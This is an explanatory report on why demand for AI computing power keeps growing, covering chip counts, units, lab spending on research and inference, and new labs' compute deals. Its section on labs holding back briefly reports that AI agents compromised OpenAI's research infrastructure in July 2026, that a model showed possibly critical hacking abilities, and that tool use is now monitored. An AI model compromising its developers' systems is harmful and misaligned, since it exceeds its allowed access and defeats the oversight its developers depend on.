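# Why demand for AI computing power keeps growing, and whether it could slow

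## What compute demand is and how it is measured

In the AI industry, *compute* means the computing power that companies use to train, study and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Thousands of these chips work together in large data centres. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven, and a top Nvidia model costs more than $30,000. The research group Epoch AI reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that roughly 20 million AI chips had shipped by late 2025, and that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more than they can get.

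Purchases of AI chips have climbed steeply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The largest AI labs need chips for training and experiments, and newer companies need them to train their own models. Services built on the models need them too, such as chatbots that reason at length before they answer, programs that write software, and video generators. Whether the growth will continue depends partly on money and electricity. The answer also depends on the definition of "compute demand", because people use the term for four different quantities, and one can slow down while another speeds up.

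### Four quantities that go by the name of demand

Installed compute is the easiest measure to count. It means the chips in data centres that are switched on and ready to work. Fewer chips are installed than sold, because a delivered chip can spend weeks or months in storage or waiting for installation.

The compute in use is smaller still, because chips sit idle part of the time. Published figures rarely account for this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines the compute a lab "uses" as the compute available to it, and its estimates leave out how busy the chips are. A lab may also use compute it doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, mostly from hyperscalers, the handful of companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet that own the biggest data centres.

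Contracts precede both. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, $14.2 billion through the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 that Meta was then paying at an annual rate of at most $800 million, roughly a third of that yearly average. Meta had committed to the full contract, but most of the chips it covered were not yet running.

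Economists define demand differently, as the amount that buyers would take at a given price. Nobody observes this directly, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to estimate it in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. It extrapolates from heavy users at Apple and Meta to software engineers worldwide, and estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second at current prices. This twentyfold range is based on usage at only a few companies.

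The difference between demand and installed compute matters most when chips are scarce. Buyers then install whatever the factories deliver, so growth in installed compute reflects the factories' output, and unmet demand shows up in prices and waiting lists. The think tank CNAS said in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become a binding constraint that year and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. In a glut, installed compute can overstate demand, because earlier orders keep arriving and it can continue to rise for some time after buyers have lost interest at the old price.

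### What the chips do

AI developers use compute for experiments, final training runs, and inference. In experiments, researchers generate data, train small models to test ideas, and start large training runs that fail or never lead to a product. The final training run then produces the model that the company releases. Inference is running the finished model to produce output for users. Experiments and final training runs make up research compute.

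According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, and a smaller part went to its well-known training runs.

### Units, and one fleet expressed in all of them

The basic unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because the numbers are very large, analysts usually measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer GB200 has 2.53 times that peak speed, so one GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e.

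Gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) measure the electric power that a group of data centres can draw, but the figure depends on what is counted. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts. Including its share of the server raises that to 1,275 watts, and including other computing equipment raises it to about 1,450. Cooling and other building loads add more. A company that announces "one gigawatt" may mean the power for the computing equipment alone or for the whole site.

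OpenAI disclosed that its fleet had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes. To convert this figure into H100 equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI put 90% odds on it covering the power of the computing equipment alone. It assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of Nvidia chips as Nvidia's sales at the time, allowing for a delay between sale and operation. A megawatt of H100s holds about 690 H100e, while a megawatt of GB200s holds about 1,210. OpenAI's mix averages roughly 920 H100e per disclosed megawatt, or about 1.7 million across all 1,900 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

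OpenAI's spending provides a check on this estimate. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on rented computing in 2025. Epoch AI used the yearly totals to estimate its rate of spending by December, divided that by the hourly rental price, and got 1.64 million H100e. The close agreement is reassuring but may be partly luck, since the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024. As a rough calculation, at $1.60 per H100e-hour, the upper end of the contract prices that the research firm SemiAnalysis found in August 2025, one H100e costs about $14,000 a year and 1.7 million cost $24 billion. OpenAI spent less than that in 2025 because its fleet more than quadrupled during the year, so for most of the year it was renting far fewer chips.

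The cost of buying computing capacity differs from the cost of renting it. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had a capital cost of $35 billion for about 1.1 GW and 700,000 H100e, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the buildings and machines behind OpenAI's 1.9 GW would have cost their owners around $60 billion, though New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips and the cost per gigawatt may well differ for Nvidia's.

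FLOP are useful for measuring the total computation a job takes. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If chips run at half their peak speed, 100,000 H100e would need about two months to do that much computation, and OpenAI's entire fleet would need three to four days if it could work as a single machine.

Tokens are the hardest unit to convert, because the number a chip can produce depends on the request. Epoch AI calculated what the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, about 8.6 million H100e, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce 500 million, one-fortieth as many. By simple proportion, the half of OpenAI's fleet that served users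 could have produced roughly 2 billion tokens per second in the first case and 50 million in the second.

### From users to chips

The fortyfold gap comes from the way inference works. During *prefill*, the chips process all the input tokens at once and store intermediate results in the *KV cache* (for "keys and values") to avoid recomputing them later. During *decode*, the chips produce the output one token at a time, and for each token they must fetch the model's parameters and the stored cache from memory. Prefill therefore depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and decode mainly on how fast data moves. Many users can share one fetch of the parameters, but each has a separate cache, which grows with the length of the text.

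For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with 50 billion active parameters performs about 100 billion FLOP per token. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones, adds computation that increases with the context length, the amount of text the model is taking into account.

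Chips never reach their advertised speed. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 real test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed. The arithmetic share is lower over a whole day, because the arithmetic units wait for memory during decode and some chips are idle at quiet hours.

These pieces combine into an identity:

*inference compute = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × computation per token ÷ share of peak speed achieved*

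The table applies it to an invented service, with round numbers for one year and the next.

| Factor | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 1.25 billion | 1.25× |
| Tasks per user per day | 10 | 15 | 1.5× |
| Tokens per task, input included | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2× |
| Computation per token | 100 billion FLOP | 120 billion FLOP | 1.2× |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 25% | 25% | none |
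| Chips needed | about 230,000 H100e | about 1.05 million H100e | 4.5× |

The starting point of about 1.2 billion tokens per second is the rate Google reported for all its platforms in 2026. No factor more than doubles in a year, but together they raise the requirement 4.5-fold, and a second year at the same pace would make the increase twentyfold. Efficiency gains lower the requirement in the same multiplicative way. If engineers halved the computation per token, the service would need half the chips, and raising the share of peak speed that the chips achieve from 25% to 30% would cut the second-year requirement to about 880,000 H100e.

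An identity is true by definition, so it doesn't explain causes. Its factors also affect one another. Longer tasks raise the computation per token through attention, and cheaper tokens may lead people to set more tasks. Still, any claim that inference demand will surge or stall is a claim about at least one of these factors.

### How much compute the world has

Buyers had taken delivery of about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of physical chips was about the same, because chips weaker than an H100 offset stronger ones. Sales are growing so fast that a one-quarter delay between sale and operation would reduce the amount running at that date by a fifth, to about 16 million H100e. A two-quarter delay would reduce it to 12 million.

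No registry of AI chips exists, so these totals are estimates. Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. To estimate how many chips it sells, Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the company's reported quarterly revenue, splits it among chip models with the help of remarks in earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip. For the third quarter of 2025, this gives about 541,000 B300 chips at about $43,000 each, with a plausible range of 461,000 to 638,000 chips.

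Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures that allow a rare check on the revenue method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, which is reasonable for an outside estimate, but Blackwell chips are more powerful and count the most in the H100e total.

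There is less evidence on the other chip designers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, and the price of a TPU from production costs plus Broadcom's margin. Its estimates for Amazon rely mainly on one company disclosure and on known data centres, and those for Huawei on outside analysts. In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top is about twice the bottom. The database also does not account for chips being retired, which matters little while most of the stock is under two years old.

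Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of levels, because an error that stays constant from year to year cancels out, but they depend on the period measured. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI fitted one trend to all sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). In October, it separated 2023, when quarterly additions grew at roughly six times a year, from the period since 2024, when they have grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

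These rates describe growth in additions. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025, growing faster than the 2.5 times rate for additions because of the earlier surge. If additions keep growing at their present rate, the stock's growth will gradually slow towards that rate.

The choice of unit can affect measured growth even more than the choice of period. H100e measure peak arithmetic, but decode depends on memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on an index that also includes memory and communication between chips, while its capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times.

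## The largest labs: training runs and experiments

Customer demand limits how much inference a company can sell, but research compute has no comparable limit. A lab can always train a larger model, train it on more text, or test another idea first. The five labs with the most compute are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. Their demand for chips depends on how much compute a single training run takes and how many trial runs precede it.

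### What one training run costs

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

*C ≈ 6ND*

C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Reading one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, as in inference. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter. N counts only active parameters, and the formula leaves out attention, which matters when the texts are long.

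Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, for example. At six operations per parameter per token, that required 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and worked mainly with 16-bit numbers, for which an H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. If the chips achieved 40% of that peak, the run took about 70 days and 27 million chip-hours, which would cost $54 million at $2 an hour.

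Labs are willing to pay for larger and larger runs because the results are partly predictable. *Scaling laws* are formulas that relate a model's error at predicting text to its size and its training data. Researchers find them by fitting a curve to many completed runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

L is the error, and E is the lowest error any model could reach, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grows, at rates that depend on the fitted exponents α and β. Enlarging only the model leaves the data term unchanged, so a lab with a given budget does best to increase both together. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount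 of data, so doubling both takes four times the compute.

With the scaling law's exponents, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor. More compute has kept helping, but removing another 30% of what remains takes a further tenfold increase each time. The law predicts only the error on text, not whether customers will pay enough for the improvement to justify the next increase.

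### Why one run needs hundreds

Fifty-four million dollars is far less than the billions that the largest labs spend on research compute. Most of the difference comes from work done before a final run.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to fit their scaling law, which assumes that engineers have chosen everything else about the run well. Theory gives engineers little help with those choices, such as how much code to mix with the web pages and books, how to arrange the model's layers, and how large a correction to make at each step. They usually train small models with each option and compare them. An option that works best in a small model can do worse than others in a large one, so they have to test the promising ones again at larger sizes.

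These trials add up quickly. Take an invented but reasonable example, in which a lab tests 300 variants at one-hundredth of the final run's compute, tries the best 30 again at one-twentieth, and then holds three rehearsals at one-third. Together, the trials use 5.5 times as much compute as the final run, which accounts for only about 15% of the total. Because the rehearsals have to resemble the final run in size, a bigger final run also requires more compute for experiments.

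*Reinforcement learning* is another large use of computing power. In this stage of training, the model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks, for example, and whatever behaviour earned a reward is strengthened. The model has to write out each attempt first, so the chips spend much of their time on inference and run at a smaller share of their peak speed.

Researchers' time used to limit how many experiments a lab could run, but that limit is loosening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the series began in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of coding agents, but the company's compute also grew a great deal, so the rise can't be attributed to the agents alone. OpenAI expects compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks diminish. If it is right,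 automating research would raise demand for chips, since each researcher could use more of them.

### How research compute divides

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. These estimates are based on reports in The Information and The New York Times, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference that summarises them. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

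One company in one year could easily be an exception. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found two more cases when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their listing documents disclosed research compute spending of $141 million and $216 million. Neither company disclosed what its final runs had cost, so Denain and Wu estimated the computation behind each released model and converted it into money:

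*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The Llama example above uses the same equation. Denain and Wu assumed that the chips achieved between 15% and 35% of their peak speed during the first and longest stage of training, and less during reinforcement learning. They put the price of a chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. To see how much these assumptions mattered, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. They also compared each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, because companies spend most of the money months before a release.

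Final training runs came to 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because the company reported only what it paid outside providers, and it also has some servers of its own. All three figures are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers are looking for bugs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

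Three companies are too few to establish a typical percentage, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI's 2024 figure was a fluke, since OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others and works in a different country. They are weaker evidence on whether followers can save on experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere. A company that did this would be expected to put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, fits that pattern, but Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, doesn't.

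Final training runs use a small share of a lab's research compute, so its need for chips follows its release schedule only loosely. If a lab cancelled every final run for a year and carried on with everything else, its research compute would fall by roughly 10% to 25%.

The balance between research and inference differs more between companies. OpenAI's research share fell from about 70% in 2024 to about half in 2025. Anthropic's was about 60% in 2025, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, which means serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue. MiniMax spent nearly four-fifths of its compute budget on research in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent 95% in the first half of that year.

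Most of Anthropic's compute spending still goes to R&D, even as the company gains customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, and its inference business seems to have paid for more research.

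The distinction between research and inference may not last. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, has said that the company's models are essentially in constant training, Muppidi reported for The Information. If models keep learning while they serve users, the same chips do both jobs, and how much of their use to count as research or inference becomes an accounting choice.

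### How fast the labs have grown

OpenAI's electricity use rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about seventeenfold over the two years by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more work per watt. Spending has risen more slowly than either. OpenAI's reported bill for rented computing grew 2.4 times in 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. If that plan holds, spending will grow faster than it did in 2025, even though the company was already very large.

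Anthropic started out spending less on compute than OpenAI, but its spending has grown faster, at 4 times a year against OpenAI's 3, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The same source puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its reported spending was $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, as much as OpenAI had spent in 2024. The third-quarter 2026 figure is equivalent to close to $40 billion a year, not far below what OpenAI planned to spend.

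Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.86 billion in the third quarter, and its ratios imply about $5.6 billion in the second, an increase of more than three-quarters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter expense went on compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. The number of chips therefore rose less than the spending did. But Anthropic was plainly short of chips, since it paid extra for half its compute. The expense pushed Anthropic into an operating loss even though its revenue grew by 47%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

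Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, over roughly two decades.

In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's computing capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and had an interest in giving a low number. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year.

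The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for all five labs, with 90% intervals for 2025. They cover research and inference together.

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
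| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1× |

The SpaceXAI figure is the most certain because nearly all the company's chips were in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and 2, and SpaceX has published details of both.

Google DeepMind's computing power is much harder to estimate, because DeepMind is one division of a company that uses AI chips for many other things. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI assumed about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business. Part of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers, and part of the other half runs search, advertising and translation. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind had 35% of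 the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. A share of one-third or two-thirds would also fit what Google has disclosed.

The same problem applies to Meta, which runs the recommendation systems that choose the posts and advertisements people see on the same kind of chips as its language models, and doesn't publish the split. Epoch AI assumed that Meta's AI lab had about half, and calls that assumption rough.

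The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million probably running worldwide. On the lower count of 12 million, the share would be about half, but a longer delay between sale and operation would lower the estimates for Google and Meta as well as the worldwide count. Epoch AI's conclusion that the top five probably used less than half seems sound. The total leaves out some of the chips that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to serve the labs' models to their own customers, which might add another 5% of the world's compute.

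Most of the remaining chips go to smaller developers, recommendation systems, scientific models and companies that run freely downloadable models. But the five labs' share is growing. Their combined compute grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. The labs can grow faster than the world total only until they are using all of it.

### What happens when a lab holds back

If the largest labs decided to slow down for safety, or a government made them, one of the strongest sources of demand might weaken. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 offers some evidence of what would happen to the chips.

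On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that hosted its computing environments for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models the company meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

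On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework. It restricted work on Astra to more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Astra-class work had therefore held about a quarter of these chips, and the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

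The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* summed this up as compute that had moved rather than stopped. The data support that reading, but they cover only one week and one kind of training. The weeks before were also unusual, because teams were still adapting to July's restrictions and most Astra work was testing new safety measures. Some of the growth in other models may therefore have been delayed work resuming, which would have happened even without limits on Astra. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, and adds that researchers reported finding other uses for the freed chips.

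The July shutdown, by contrast, sharply reduced the compute that went to reinforcement learning, because teams had to rebuild their workflows before they could use the chips again. When only one model is limited, other work can take its place, but a shutdown of shared infrastructure stops many projects at once. Even then, the fall was in how much the chips were used. Labs mostly rent chips under long contracts, typically five years, so a lab that pauses for a few weeks keeps paying for them and has a strong reason to use them for other work.

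Safety work also takes compute. OpenAI now monitors its more capable models during reinforcement learning and during tests where they can use tools. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. At that rate, a lab monitoring inference on 100,000 H100e would need about 20,000 more for the monitors.

If one lab gave up chips, others would probably take them. SpaceX provides an example, although safety wasn't its reason. From May 2026 it rented all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October. This left SpaceXAI with fewer chips for its own models, but the chips stayed in use.

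A wider slowdown is no longer a fringe idea inside the labs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

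OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing for its share sale as a sign that it won't slow frontier AI development on its own and would want the whole industry to act together.

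The employees' proposals would have very different effects on demand. Some employees want to keep the strongest models for internal use. A lab that did this would lose sales but keep training, and its staff could use the models to run even more experiments. Halting all training of new models would free far more compute. If research takes between half and two-thirds of the compute at all five labs, a complete halt at the end of 2025 would have freed 3 to 4 million H100e. That is a fifth to a quarter of the AI compute then running worldwide, and about as much as chip companies sold in three or four months of that year. Labs could also use many of those chips to serve customers, which they have lacked the capacity to do fully.

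A law could have more effect than a voluntary pause because it would bind all the labs. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would give the government power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But a lab could comply with such a limit and still buy chips to serve more users or run safety research. To reduce demand for chips directly, a law would have to restrict computation itself.

For these reasons, a safety pause would mostly redirect compute if it covered only one model, one lab or a few months. A long, general pause could still reduce demand, mainly by changing the labs' expectations. Labs order chips years in advance because they expect to sell better models, and a lab that can't release those models has less reason to order chips and less revenue to pay for them. Anthropic's orders showed no sign of such a reduction at the beginning of November 2026. In its amended filing,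 the company warned that it might imminently meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated, AI-driven progress. In the same filing, it raised its commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

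## New companies that train their own models

If OpenAI or Anthropic ordered fewer chips, other companies might order more. New labs are among the most likely buyers, because they can use chips for research before they have any customers. Well-known researchers from OpenAI, Google and Meta founded the best-funded of these labs between 2024 and 2026, and investors gave several of them more than a billion dollars before they had anything to sell.

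### The founders and what they train

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company has about 50 employees, has released nothing, and has said very little publicly about its methods. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and chose to start selling early. Its service Tinker lets customers adapt existing models, and it has also released its own 975-billion-parameter language model, Inkling. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a comparison of six new labs by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that Inkling ranked thirteenth among roughly a hundred models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

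Misha Laskin and another former Google DeepMind researcher founded Reflection AI in March 2024. It trains models that anyone can download, and it released the first, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, on 16 October 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam scored below the best Chinese open models on a common test of command-line tasks, and that Meta released a larger open model the day before Beam's release.

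Discovery Loop is the newest of the six. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company wants to automate research with agents that propose a change, run the experiment, and use the result to decide what to try next. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports that a team of 43 had run more than 5,000 of these loops by 2 December, and that its experiments were on a par with those of much larger organisations. He gives no chip count for this comparison.

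Two of the founders think the large labs are training the wrong kind of model. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in late 2025 to build systems that learn from their own experience through reinforcement learning, with little reliance on human text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs at about the same time to train world models, which predict how a situation will develop. Futurum Group's *Yann LeCun's AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* describes his argument that much of the real world is unpredictable in detail, so a model that tries to predict every pixel or token is bound to be imprecise. LeCun's design predicts a more abstract description instead.

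New labs keep appearing. Two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, raised $110 million for a lab called Noeri in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Mirendil, which wants to speed up AI development, trains on TPUs and GPUs at Google (Mowry, 2026, *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications*). Another company raised $1 billion in nine months without a product (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*). Nobody keeps a register of new labs, so any count is probably too low.

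### The compute they have secured

Thinking Machines has announced the largest plan. In a joint statement that Nvidia published on 10 March 2026, Thinking Machines and Nvidia said they would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. Nvidia also invested an undisclosed sum in the lab. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) noted that only the largest labs had approached a gigawatt.

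It isn't clear how Thinking Machines will pay for the gigawatt. The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes 'significant investment' in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) values the commitment at tens of billions of dollars, but the lab's known funding is a $2 billion seed round plus Nvidia's stake. As of August 2026, FutureSearch could find no announced site, hosting partner or power contract for it. The lab's smaller deals are more definite. In April it agreed to spend single-digit billions of dollars on Nvidia GB300 chips at Google Cloud, which FutureSearch converts to between 50 and 200 megawatts. In May it ordered 5,000 B300 chips, or about 10 megawatts, for $472 million.

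Reflection's contract is smaller, but its chips are already running. Reflection said it would pay SpaceX $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029 for GB300 chips in the Colossus 2 data centre, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026). The payments add up to $6.3 billion over 42 months, but The Star's *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026) reported that either company can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The firm commitment was therefore about six months of payments, or $900 million, at signing, and has been only three months of payments since October.

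Neither company has said how many chips this buys, but SpaceX's other contracts allow a rough estimate. Anthropic pays about $3,800 per chip per month. Google pays $920 million a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute*. That works out to about $8,400 for each of its 110,000 chips. At those prices, Reflection would have between 18,000 and 39,000 chips, or roughly 45,000 to 100,000 H100e. That is 3% to 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

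The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) reports that Reflection signed a second contract in July, worth more than $1 billion through 2029, with the cloud company Nebius. FutureSearch estimates that the two contracts together provide 0.08 to 0.12 GW. The true figure could be lower. SemiAnalysis estimates that renting out a gigawatt on such terms brings in about $50 billion a year, and at that price Reflection's payments to SpaceX would buy less than 0.04 GW.

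The other four labs have not published amounts of compute. SSI announced a partnership with Nvidia in July 2026, with a planned investment of $5 billion, and said it would increase its compute tenfold within a year, but it has never disclosed the starting point. According to PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), Ineffable chose Google Cloud as its preferred provider in June and is due to get one of the largest clusters of Vera Rubin chips there. Google also supplies Discovery Loop for at least its first year, and AMI Labs has a contract with Nebius.

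### Why a new lab spends before it earns

A new company has to finish its model before anyone will pay for it, and training costs the same whether the model attracts ten customers or ten million. The model also has to be good enough to compete with those that customers can already use, including open models they can download for free.

The minimum depends on how good the model has to be. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 100,000 H100e for about two months. At $2 per H100e-hour, that final run would cost nearly $300 million. If final runs take 10% to 25% of research compute, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, total research compute would cost between $1.1 billion and $2.8 billion. Discovery Loop's seed round of $1.2 billion would cover the low estimate, with almost nothing left for salaries. Ineffable's $1.1 billion would cover only the compute, and AMI Labs'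 $1.03 billion would fall short. Grok 4 also dates from 2025, so a lab that matched it now would still be well behind the leaders.

Reflection, for example, paid SpaceX about $525 million between 1 July and the release of its Beam model on 16 October. Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the fifth-best model had 54. Reflection reportedly plans to release a larger model in early 2027, and it will have paid SpaceX roughly another $450 million by mid-January.

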